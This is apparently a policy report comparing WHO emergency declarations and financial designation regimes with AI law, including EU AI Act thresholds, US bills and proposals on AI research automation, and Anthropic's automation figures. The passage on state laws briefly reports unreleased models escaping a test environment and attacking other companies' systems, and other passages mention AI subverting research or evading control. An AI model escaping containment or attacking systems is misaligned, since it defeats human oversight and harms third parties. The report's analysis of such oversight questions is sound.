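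The committee had practical reasons for caution. Congo and the WHO were already running a large response with an effective vaccine, and Uganda had prepared for months and contained its cases quickly. Committee members feared that governments would react to a declaration by closing borders and cancelling flights, which would delay supplies and staff. If they were right, an earlier declaration could have made the epidemic worse. Critics such as Michael Osterholm, an American epidemiologist, thought the greater danger was that the virus would reach a big city while the world paid too little attention.

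### COVID-19 and the month after the alarm

On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The committee of 15 experts met on 22 and 23 January and split almost evenly. Some members thought it was too early for a yes-or-no measure. The members asked the Chinese authorities for more data (Villarreal, 2022). By 30 January the WHO had counted 7,818 confirmed cases in 19 countries, about 13 times as many as a week before, partly because China was testing more people. The committee met again that day and recommended a declaration, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, followed its advice.

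Patel and George, in *Updating the International Health Regulations* (2021), say it is widely accepted that the declaration was late and that the delay led to deaths. Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) makes a similar complaint on legal grounds, arguing that the WHO and its advisers had not properly applied the criteria governments had agreed on.

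The week's delay probably did less harm than the month of waiting that followed. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO member states had asked for, agreed in 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January. It also described February 2020 as a lost month, in which most governments waited instead of preparing hospitals, tests and protective equipment. If infections double every week, they double once during a week's delay and four times during a lost month.

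The declaration's intended audience may be part of the explanation. Jee, a member of the committee, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that one purpose of the declaration was to warn countries with weak public health systems. Tedros stressed the same concern when he announced the decision, according to *World Health Organization declares novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) sixth public health emergency* (2020). Officials in wealthy countries could easily have concluded that the warning was meant for others.

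Many governments also lacked the means to respond. Patel and George cite a review of 182 countries in which only about half had adequate operational readiness. But they add that countries meeting the WHO's minimum standards struggled too, so a lack of resources explains only some of the inaction.

South Korea's health officials met test manufacturers on 27 January, three days before the WHO declared a PHEIC, and approved the first test on 4 February. They remembered MERS, another coronavirus, which had spread through the country's hospitals in 2015. This suggests that a government ready to act could do so without waiting for a PHEIC, though other governments waited even after the declaration.

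### Mpox and a divided committee

The United Kingdom reported a case of mpox to the WHO on 7 May 2022, and within weeks the disease was spreading in many countries where it had been rare. A committee advised against declaring a PHEIC on 23 June, when there were more than 2,100 cases. When the committee met again on 21 July, six members favoured a declaration and nine opposed it. Tedros declared a PHEIC two days later, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

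The opponents pointed out that few patients had died and that most cases were in about a dozen countries. The disease was spreading mainly among men who have sex with men, and the opponents argued that health services could reach these men without a global alarm and that a declaration might expose them to stigma. The supporters thought the outbreak clearly met the definition of a PHEIC. They expected further waves and suspected that many infections were going unreported.

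Severity and spread are proper considerations under the Regulations, but Article 12 does not list stigma. Stigma still mattered, because men who fear exposure may avoid testing. Tedros answered that the outbreak had spread rapidly through new modes of transmission that scientists did not understand well enough. He explained his decision and made the split public, so outsiders could see that the experts had disagreed and why. They could seldom learn this from earlier declarations.

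New cases peaked the following month and then fell. The United States declared its own emergency on 4 August, health services offered more vaccine, and many men at risk said they were having sex with fewer partners. Some of these changes had begun before the PHEIC, so the fall in cases isn't good evidence that the declaration worked.

The benefits were also uneven. Congo, which had suffered from mpox for decades, received its first vaccine doses only in September 2024, three weeks after the WHO declared the second mpox emergency. The first declaration had not brought the vaccine to the country with the most deaths. Foreign neglect was only part of the reason, because Congo's own regulators did not approve the vaccine until June 2024.

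### The quick alarm of 2026

Tedros went further in May 2026 and declared a PHEIC for Ebola before convening a committee. He noted in a briefing that this was a first (WHO, 2026). He had consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda, and the committee supported him when it met on 19 May.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasons under each part of the definition. Laboratories had confirmed only ten cases, two of them in Uganda's capital, but there were 246 suspected cases in Congo. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for this strain.

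In June 2019, as in 2026, Ebola had crossed from Congo into Uganda and the WHO rated the global risk as low. The WHO did not declare an emergency then, after about 1,400 deaths, but did in 2026 after ten confirmed cases. The missing vaccine and the signs of hidden spread justify some of the difference. Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026), in *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, add that the West African epidemic gave institutions strong reasons to act early on Ebola. But that epidemic also preceded the 2019 decision, so it cannot explain why the WHO did not act early then.

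Craig and colleagues compare the Ebola outbreak with a hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship *MV Hondius*. By 13 May 2026, hantavirus had infected 11 people on the ship and killed three of them. The early death rates were similar, at 27 percent for hantavirus and 33 percent for the suspected Ebola cases, but the WHO declared only the Ebola outbreak a PHEIC. People usually catch hantavirus from rodents and rarely from each other, so the ship's outbreak was unlikely to grow. A threshold based on the death rate would have treated the two outbreaks alike.

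Despite this speed, the epidemic had killed more than 5,000 people by November. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks to 17 November occurred outside treatment centres, a sign that health workers were still finding many patients too late. Travellers had also carried the virus to Kenya and Nigeria.

The response did expand. A joint statement by the United Nations and its partners reports that the number of laboratories rose from two to more than two dozen and that the affected areas had nearly 2,000 treatment beds (allAfrica, *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak*, 2026). Most of the early centres of the epidemic were under control, but fighting and late pay still held back the work elsewhere. The epidemic might have been worse without the early alarm, though nobody can say by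 how much.

### How committees explain their advice

In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) reviewed 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks, including some that never became PHEICs. For each statement, they recorded which of the three criteria in the PHEIC definition (an extraordinary event, international spread and a need for coordination) the committee cited and how it explained its view.

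Mullen and colleagues found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and applied them inconsistently. Many statements did not make clear which criteria an outbreak had met, or why. The researchers therefore wanted standard guidelines for interpreting each criterion, and wanted committees to be required to state which criteria they had based their advice on.

Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025), extended this work to 101 statements. They used inductive thematic analysis, which draws recurring themes from the texts instead of sorting passages into preset categories. They confirmed that committees had applied the criteria inconsistently. They also found that statements since COVID-19 were more detailed, more clearly structured and more attentive to the three criteria, both when an emergency began and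 when it ended. They too recommended a standard interpretation of the criteria, and clearer communication.

Both studies examined what committees published, because the discussions are private. A committee may reason well but summarize its reasoning poorly, or write a tidy justification for a decision it made on other grounds. Hemmat and colleagues therefore found that explanations improved, but not whether decisions became more consistent. Outbreaks also differ so much that two opposite decisions can both be correct. The finding that committees failed to name the criteria is more secure than the finding of inconsistency, because readers can check it without judging the outbreaks.

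### Travel bans and the incentive to stay silent

The WHO nearly always advises against closing borders. In May 2026 it wrote that such measures "have no basis in science" and push travellers towards unmonitored crossings. Governments often ignore this advice. During the West African Ebola epidemic, Rhymer and Speare (2017) counted 58 countries whose travel restrictions went beyond the WHO's recommendations. By 27 February 2020, 38 countries had reported significant COVID-19 travel restrictions to the WHO, although it had advised against them in January.

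It is harder to tell whether declarations cause these restrictions. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop argued in *Provoking Barriers* (2017) that the 2014 declaration itself encouraged governments to impose them. A PHEIC gives a worried minister an official reason to act, but so does news of the disease. Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries in late October 2014, nearly three months after the declaration and a few weeks after doctors diagnosed Ebola in Texas.

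The two effects are easier to separate in South Africa's case in 2021. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November, and within three days Britain, the European Union and the United States moved to restrict travel from southern Africa. The COVID-19 PHEIC had been in force for almost two years, so the report alone set off the bans, without a new declaration. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in detecting variants.

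The problem also predates the PHEIC. In *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* (2022), the epidemiologist David Heymann recalls that under the 1969 version of the Regulations some countries did not report infections because they feared economic sanctions. The losses can be large. One study estimated that H1N1 cost Mexico's tourist industry about $2.8 billion in 2009, although travellers would have avoided a new and apparently deadly disease whatever the WHO had called it.

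A government considering whether to report an outbreak therefore has to expect restrictions whether or not a PHEIC follows, and a declaration probably makes them somewhat more likely. No one knows how often this leads governments to delay, because successful concealment leaves no record. South Africa and Mexico both reported quickly despite the risk, but other governments may have become more hesitant after seeing their losses.

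### Money after an alarm

Declarations are meant to attract money, but large sums usually arrive when an outbreak has also become more frightening. In Congo, the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the Ebola response on 24 July 2019, a week after the PHEIC declaration and ten days after the first case in Goma. Britain had promised up to £50 million two days before the declaration. The virus's spread to Goma, a large city, gave donors reason to give more and also prompted the declaration.

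New infections in Congo fell over the following months, but Congo's president had also put new people in charge of the response that July, and health workers were vaccinating more widely. To measure the effect of a PHEIC, researchers would need comparable outbreaks with and without one. They lack these because the WHO has made only nine declarations, all for events it considered unusually serious.

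Even a successful appeal may not bring money quickly. The health economist Karen Grépin found that donors had pledged about $2.9 billion for the West African Ebola epidemic by the end of 2014 but had paid only around $1.1 billion. The WHO can draw immediately on a contingency fund, and Tedros had released $3.9 million from it for the new Ebola outbreak by 20 May 2026. That is enough to send a team and supplies but far too little to run treatment centres across several provinces.

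The delay between promises and payments strengthens CGD's case for tying money to alert levels in advance. The 2009 vaccine contracts show the danger of this approach, since they committed governments to spending based on a poor indicator. The pandemic bonds failed in the opposite way, because their conditions prevented payment for a severe epidemic.

### Discretion and its critics

The record supports the WHO's refusal to use a fixed numerical threshold. When the Director-General made the declarations, there were ten confirmed cases of Ebola in 2026, 7,818 of COVID-19 in 2020 and more than 17,000 of mpox in 2022. A threshold of 1,000 cases would have delayed the Ebola declaration, and a threshold of ten would have produced many false alarms over lesser outbreaks. Someone has to judge how an unfamiliar disease is likely to spread and what doctors can do about it.

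This argument justifies using judgment about the facts, but not changing the question, as the committee did in April 2019 when it asked whether a declaration would help. Political and economic concerns enter most easily when the committee asks that question, because it can defend nearly any decision by predicting how other governments will behave. The same latitude explains why critics could accuse the WHO of panic in 2009 and of timidity in 2014.

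Officials should still consider the consequences of a declaration, such as whether it would lead neighbouring countries to close their borders to medical staff. A committee could judge separately whether the outbreak meets the definition and whether a declaration would do more good than harm. Critics could then dispute the forecast of harm without having to guess whether it had influenced the medical assessment. Governments would have to amend the Regulations to give the second judgement legal weight.

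Both studies of the committees recommend a standard interpretation of the criteria, which would be easier to introduce. It could explain what makes a known disease extraordinary without setting a number of cases. The 2026 declaration comes close by listing the evidence under each criterion. If the Director-General decides against a declaration in a similar outbreak, critics could ask which of those facts was different.

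## Where AI laws and proposals use designation

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains a designation procedure. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, put extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Commission starts from a numerical threshold, as the Basel Committee does with banks. It can also designate a model below the threshold after weighing a list of factors, as FSOC does with companies. US federal versions are still bills and proposals.

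### The EU's computing threshold

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies one as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. These comparisons are difficult, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

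Fenwick, an invented developer, plans a model with 100 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It will train the model on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴.

That is below the threshold. Fenwick then adds a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. This takes another 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The Act counts the cumulative total, which is now 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the presumption applies.

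Fenwick must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. If the training plan shows that the total will exceed the threshold, the deadline can pass before training ends. G-SIB scores, by comparison, depend on figures from the previous year.

Fenwick must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission was due to gain the power in August 2026 to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

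Fenwick can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It might show, for instance, that most of the computation went into processing video and that the model does far worse than leading models at reasoning and coding. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its status. Fenwick therefore has to make the case for an exemption, unlike in the FSOC process, where the regulator must justify a designation before it takes effect.

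### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training
- the kinds of input and output
- test results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- the model's reach among businesses
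- the number of registered individual users

The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. Like the ten factors in section 113, the list otherwise has no weights or cut-offs.

A scientific panel of independent experts can start the process under Article 90 by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 or poses a concrete risk at EU level. Bommasani and colleagues point out that these alerts can catch models that the numerical thresholds miss. The panel must give reasons for an alert, but the Commission does not have to act on it. Even so, the panel has more initiative than the WHO's Emergency Committee, which meets only when the Director-General convenes it.

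A developer whose model the Commission has designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it offers new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again. The Act does not require a yearly review like FSOC's. The developer can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The Commission can amend the computing threshold and the Annex XIII criteria without a new act of the European Parliament, although the Parliament and the member states can object. It must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has published that list, designated any model on its own initiative or ruled on a developer's rebuttal. Until such decisions are public, developers have little basis for predicting how the Commission will weigh the criteria.

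The criteria include a model's autonomy but not AI research automation. The Act's preamble mentions models that train other models as a possible source of systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when assessing risks. So automation may affect what a developer has to examine once its model is in the category, but no set level of automation puts a model there.

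The Act's reach over models that a company uses only for its own research is also debatable. The duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and the preamble exempts some purely internal uses. But the preamble also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

### Systemic risk in AI and in finance

The Act takes the term "systemic risk" from finance, where it has a different meaning. EU financial law defines it as the risk of a disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the AI Act's definition is too narrow because it ties the risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Research on finance focuses more on how institutions affect one another, since a small bank's failure can spread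 to many others through its debts.

On this view, a computing threshold can miss a modest model that hospitals and government agencies all depend on, and needlessly cover a huge model that hardly anyone uses. Hacker and colleagues also want regulators to look for failures that several models share, and for harm that arises when a company builds a model into a large online platform or a public institution.

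Their criticism is persuasive for risks that come from widespread use. It is less persuasive for AI research automation, where a single developer could create much of the danger before the public uses the model. Connections between developers could still matter. If three companies used the same coding model to build their next systems, a hidden flaw could spread to all three, and separate thresholds for each new system would not reveal the connection.

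### The case for designating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want the trigger to depend on the company instead of the model. Their sample legal text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research and development of general-purpose AI, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest that lawmakers could use spending on computing power instead.

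They argue that computing thresholds became outdated almost as soon as lawmakers proposed them. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Shortly after the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers when it had more time to work on them. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but outperformed many larger models in coding and mathematics, so training computation had become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities.

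The computation is also hard to count. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier point, or a developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and a legislator has to decide whether to include the extra operations. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, which directly concerns AI research automation, a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train an equally capable model below the threshold. A rule could cover the new model because of its origin, but officials would then have to judge how much the AI and the human researchers each contributed to the discovery.

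A spending threshold avoids these questions and exempts start-ups. The companies above it are also likely to change less often than their models. The duties could then cover practices that a rule about models might miss, such as how a company guards its research secrets or vets its staff.

### The analogy with financial regulation

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and insurers, which US law often regulates as whole companies. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next. They think AI is closer to banking, because a developer must keep defending a widely used system against new attacks. They also expect such systems to pose systemic risks like those of large financial institutions, since a single successful attack could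 disrupt businesses across the economy.

They also apply the argument to automated research. A model that does not share its developer's aims might help build new models or monitor the company's security, so one failure could spread through everything else the developer makes. This resembles the concern about interconnectedness in finance, except that the connections are inside one company.

The analogy supports supervising the company continuously. It supports a fixed spending threshold less strongly, because simple size thresholds have also caused problems in finance, for example with Silicon Valley Bank.

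Companies might evade the trigger by dividing their research spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a move would be obvious. They concede that regulating the biggest spenders would not be enough if many companies could build models capable of helping with biological weapons.

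Automation could make that problem worse. If AI systems did research more cheaply than people, a developer might make faster progress while spending less, and so fall below the threshold just as it became more dangerous. The leading developers now spend far more than $1 billion a year, so this is more a reason to revisit the threshold regularly than to reject it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against making a model's dangerous properties the trigger, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. The same concern applies to a trigger based on a company's own measurements of research automation.

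### Bank thresholds in the California report

Bommasani and colleagues also use bank regulation as an example, citing the $250 billion asset threshold in US law to show how a threshold can direct officials' attention to a small group of companies. They describe banks above it as "designated", but the stricter standards apply to those banks automatically, without the individual findings that FSOC makes.

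They do not recommend copying the threshold. They sort possible AI thresholds into four groups, based on the developer, the cost of the model, the model's properties or its effect on the public. They advise lawmakers to choose one that fits the law's purpose. For example, a law meant to protect start-ups might use company size, and a law against misuse might use tests of dangerous capabilities. They find tests and measures of public impact promising for safety rules, but note that experts have not agreed on which tests to trust.

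Bommasani and colleagues think that if lawmakers use a computing threshold at all, it works best as an easy-to-apply first filter for developers that deserve a closer look. FSOC used its 2012 screen this way. Bommasani and colleagues are also cautious about company-wide measures such as headcount, but this conflicts only partly with Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. A $1 billion threshold for AI research would not cover a large manufacturer that was just trying out AI, but it could still miss a small developer with an influential model.

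### State laws and federal proposals

California and New York have enacted safety laws for developers of the most advanced models. IFP notes that both require companies to publish safety frameworks that also apply to models used only internally. Neither requires disclosure specific to automated research. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked other companies' systems. According to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose this.

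Three texts from members of the U.S. House of Representatives would go further: the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026). The third concerns testing by the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). IFP separately proposes guidelines from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI.

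| Text | Trigger | Who decides | How a developer can object | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Imminent catastrophic risk from a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Secretary | Hearing, then federal court | Limits on developing, releasing or internally using the model | Bill, introduced July 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Thresholds set by regulation, then a reportable event | Commerce Secretary | No procedure for the designation, but a hearing before any fine | Report within seven days | Bill, introduced June 2026 |
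| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | A testing agreement with NIST | NIST's director | Refuse the agreement | Disclosure and testing of research automation | Draft, 20 August 2026 |
| IFP guidelines | Risk thresholds for automated research | CAISI sets the thresholds | None specified | Officials consider moving resources to other work | Think tank proposal |

The FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee as of 9 September, according to *US HB9925* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan. It is unconfirmed whether any of the three texts has advanced since then.

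### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It sets thresholds for both models and companies. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heavier duties apply to two groups of larger developers, defined by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months.

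| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Public safety framework, yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

The totals include affiliated companies, which makes it harder to avoid the thresholds by splitting up a business. Rep. Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, defends the link to research spending as a way to spare smaller innovators (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

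If Fenwick spends $400 million a year on AI, its three-year total of $1.2 billion is enough for the "large" group, but its annual spending is well below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. However, Fenwick's model took only 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the FRONTIER Act would not cover Fenwick at all. The EU would still presume that the model poses a systemic risk.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. This would keep officials from gradually extending the law to smaller companies and let them release developers from it when computing becomes cheaper. But the Act directs the Under Secretary to account for more efficient algorithms, which could make models dangerous with less computation. If automated research made algorithms much more efficient, only Congress could lower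 the thresholds.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The provision is aimed at laws such as California's and New York's. A single national standard would be simpler for companies, but it would leave fewer places to try a different trigger.

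### Emergency orders

The most powerful trigger in the FRONTIER Act is the emergency order, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Internal use would include using the model to do AI research. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

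The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too close. Suppose that Fenwick has since trained a larger model and receives a provisional order on 1 March:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 March | Last day for Fenwick to request a hearing |
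| 10 April | Latest decision, if Fenwick requested the hearing on the last day |
| 12 April | The Secretary issues a final order with written findings |
| 15 April | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final order |
| 11 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Fenwick could challenge the provisional order in court before the final one only on constitutional grounds. Once the final order was issued, it could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would apply the "arbitrary and capricious" standard that FSOC faced in the MetLife case.

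The Secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only after making a new finding based on current facts. Without renewal, the restriction would end, whereas an FSOC designation continues by default. Fenwick could also apply for release at any time and would get an answer within 14 days.

The main obstacle to using these orders against automated research is the definition of catastrophic risk. A model must be likely enough to contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Faster AI progress is not one of these, so the Secretary would have to show how automated research at Fenwick created a risk of such an incident.

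Requiring officials to describe a specific danger protects companies from an order based only on a general fear of acceleration. But it could also delay action, because the danger may be hard to describe if the models are changing quickly. Independent verifiers could provide some warning, because they would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it.

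The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's use of a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An agency that wanted a separate automation trigger based on that risk would need new legislation that expressly refers to this section.

Such powers require technical staff who can judge the evidence. A LessWrong commentary criticizes the bill on this point in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and expects that managing a response to automated research would cost substantially more.

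### Reports on automated research

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act refers directly to automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would set capability or other thresholds by regulation and designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. In setting the thresholds, the Secretary would give particular weight to whether a model could engage in the activities the bill makes reportable.

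One of those activities is a model's ability, "when unprompted", to materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI. The developer would have to report this ability within seven days if they knew or reasonably believed that it could have serious consequences for national security or public safety. The same ability could therefore help bring a model under the law and later require its developer to file a report.

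The word "unprompted" could exclude most research automation. If Fenwick's staff tell an AI system to run a hundred experiments overnight, the system is following instructions even if it makes every later decision itself. A strict reading would cover only a system that began such work without being asked. Such behavior would be alarming, but a company could automate nearly all its research without it happening.

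The consequences are also mild. The government could not use a report to regulate the developer or penalize it for the reported activity, although it could use the information to prevent a risk to the public. This protection would give companies a reason to be candid. But the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each violation of the reporting rules, counting each day of a continuing violation separately.

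George Whitesides's Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would collect information without setting a threshold. NIST could agree to test a frontier system before release only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI to develop that system. The disclosure could include the company's existing metrics and an estimate of how much of the work no human had reviewed. NIST would also have to test whether the system could do AI research on its own.

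These disclosures would help officials choose a threshold later. They would also provide evidence about the oversight gap, which partly measures work done without human review. But a company with worrying figures could refuse the testing agreement, and NIST would then learn less than it might have under a less demanding agreement.

### The Institute for Progress's thresholds

IFP comes closest to proposing a trigger for research automation itself. It wants CAISI to consult AI companies, chip makers and independent evaluators and write guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated research. The guidelines would also cover how much human oversight such research needs and which kinds of research are safer.

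If a threshold were crossed, officials would consider moving researchers and computing power from automated AI research to safety research, defences against AI misuse or wider use of existing AI systems. IFP does not want the government to commit to these steps now, and says officials need not follow the guidelines exactly. This is a form of guided discretion, but the proposal does not yet include the numbers officials would use.

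Agreeing on thresholds early might help people who disagree about the future accept the same rule. Sceptics who think automation will never greatly speed up AI development expect the threshold to remain uncrossed and the rule to impose little burden, while people who fear rapid acceleration get a plan for it. This works only if both groups trust the measurement, and IFP leaves the choice of indicators to CAISI.

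IFP also does not specify who would decide that a threshold had been crossed or how a company could object. It says that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate such a shift of resources. That rules out leaving the decision to CAISI's experts alone, but the President, a department or Congress could still make it.

### Declaring an AI emergency

Some writers ask who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, a question the International Health Regulations answer for disease. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this question and treats it as a problem of institutions as well as technology.

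In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Truby wants governments to prepare response plans in advance. He imagines a morning when card payments fail, ambulances go to the wrong addresses and people no longer trust emergency broadcasts. The first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and officials might learn only later that AI was involved.

If a trigger required officials to prove that AI caused an event before declaring an emergency, the declaration could come too late to help. The WHO avoids this problem because its definition of disease covers illness of any origin. An AI rule could similarly depend on the damage and its spread across borders, and leave investigators to establish the cause.

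*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China is working on a national version by extending its general emergency framework to advanced AI. The framework covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, but detailed procedures for the first two phases are still being developed. The paper suggests basing them on AI companies' safety policies, which set out tests for dangerous capabilities and the protective measures that follow. This could connect technical indicators to official warnings within China.

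### What AI law has borrowed

The clearest borrowings from finance are a term and two analogies.

| Model | Where it appears | Kind of borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | EU AI Act | Enacted law, with a different definition |
| Regulation of whole financial companies | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Analogy, with sample legal text |
| $250 billion bank threshold | Bommasani and colleagues | Analogy |

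None of the laws and proposals discussed here adopts FSOC's two-thirds vote, the relative scores for global banks or the countercyclical buffer's sliding scale. None gives an international official the power to declare AI emergencies, as the WHO Director-General can declare public health emergencies. Some provisions, such as the unweighted list in Annex XIII and the expiry dates for emergency orders, resemble parts of those regimes, but the drafters did not necessarily copy them.

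We found no proposal in these texts to apply any of the four regimes as a whole to AI research automation. Ball and Ramakrishnan come closest on the financial side, because they use banking to justify supervising developers and include automated research among the risks. But their trigger is how much a company spends, so a developer above the threshold would have the same status whether people or AI systems did its research.

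## Testing the designs on measures of AI research automation

Researchers and AI developers have published several indicators that a trigger for AI research automation could use. The indicators measure different things, so they would not all start a duty at the same time.

### The metrics of Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics, which cover the extent of automation, the pace of progress and the state of oversight.

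| Subject | Examples | Who could report them |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | Tests of AI systems on research tasks, number of human researchers, share of research spending that goes to capital such as computers | Companies, with outside estimates of headcount and computing power |
| Pace of progress | The same tests run separately on safety and capabilities research, staff surveys | Companies |
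| Oversight | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, attempts by AI systems to subvert the research | Companies, with some figures going confidentially to governments |

Metrics that are easy to collect are often hard to interpret. A company can easily count its researchers, but a fall in their number could result from automation or from a bad year for the business. Looking back at which AI-made errors escaped review would reveal much more about oversight, but Chan and colleagues rate this among the most laborious metrics. They recommend reading the metrics together. For example, they would worry if a company gave AI systems more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in those systems' work.

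*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) objects that such metrics lag behind the automation they track, and that nobody knows what value would indicate too much risk. The first objection is too broad, because a test can show that a system is able to do a job before the company gives it that job. The second applies to every metric in the table.

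### The share of research that Claude leads

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported in September 2026 that the company's Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

Anthropic uses an scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

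Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company built this prototype index from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to judge AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The index can also rise abruptly. A task counts in full once it moves from AL3 to AL4, even if the work goes only slightly faster. In August, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, so nearly two-thirds of it was one level below "leads". A modest improvement in Claude could move much of that work up at once.

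A high share does not show how well people supervise the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve a result at AL4 without understanding it. Anthropic publishes separate figures on supervision. About 30,000 AI agents worked on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and its monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week. Staff reviewed about 50 of these, and automated reviewers handled the rest.

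### Anthropic's test of a twofold acceleration

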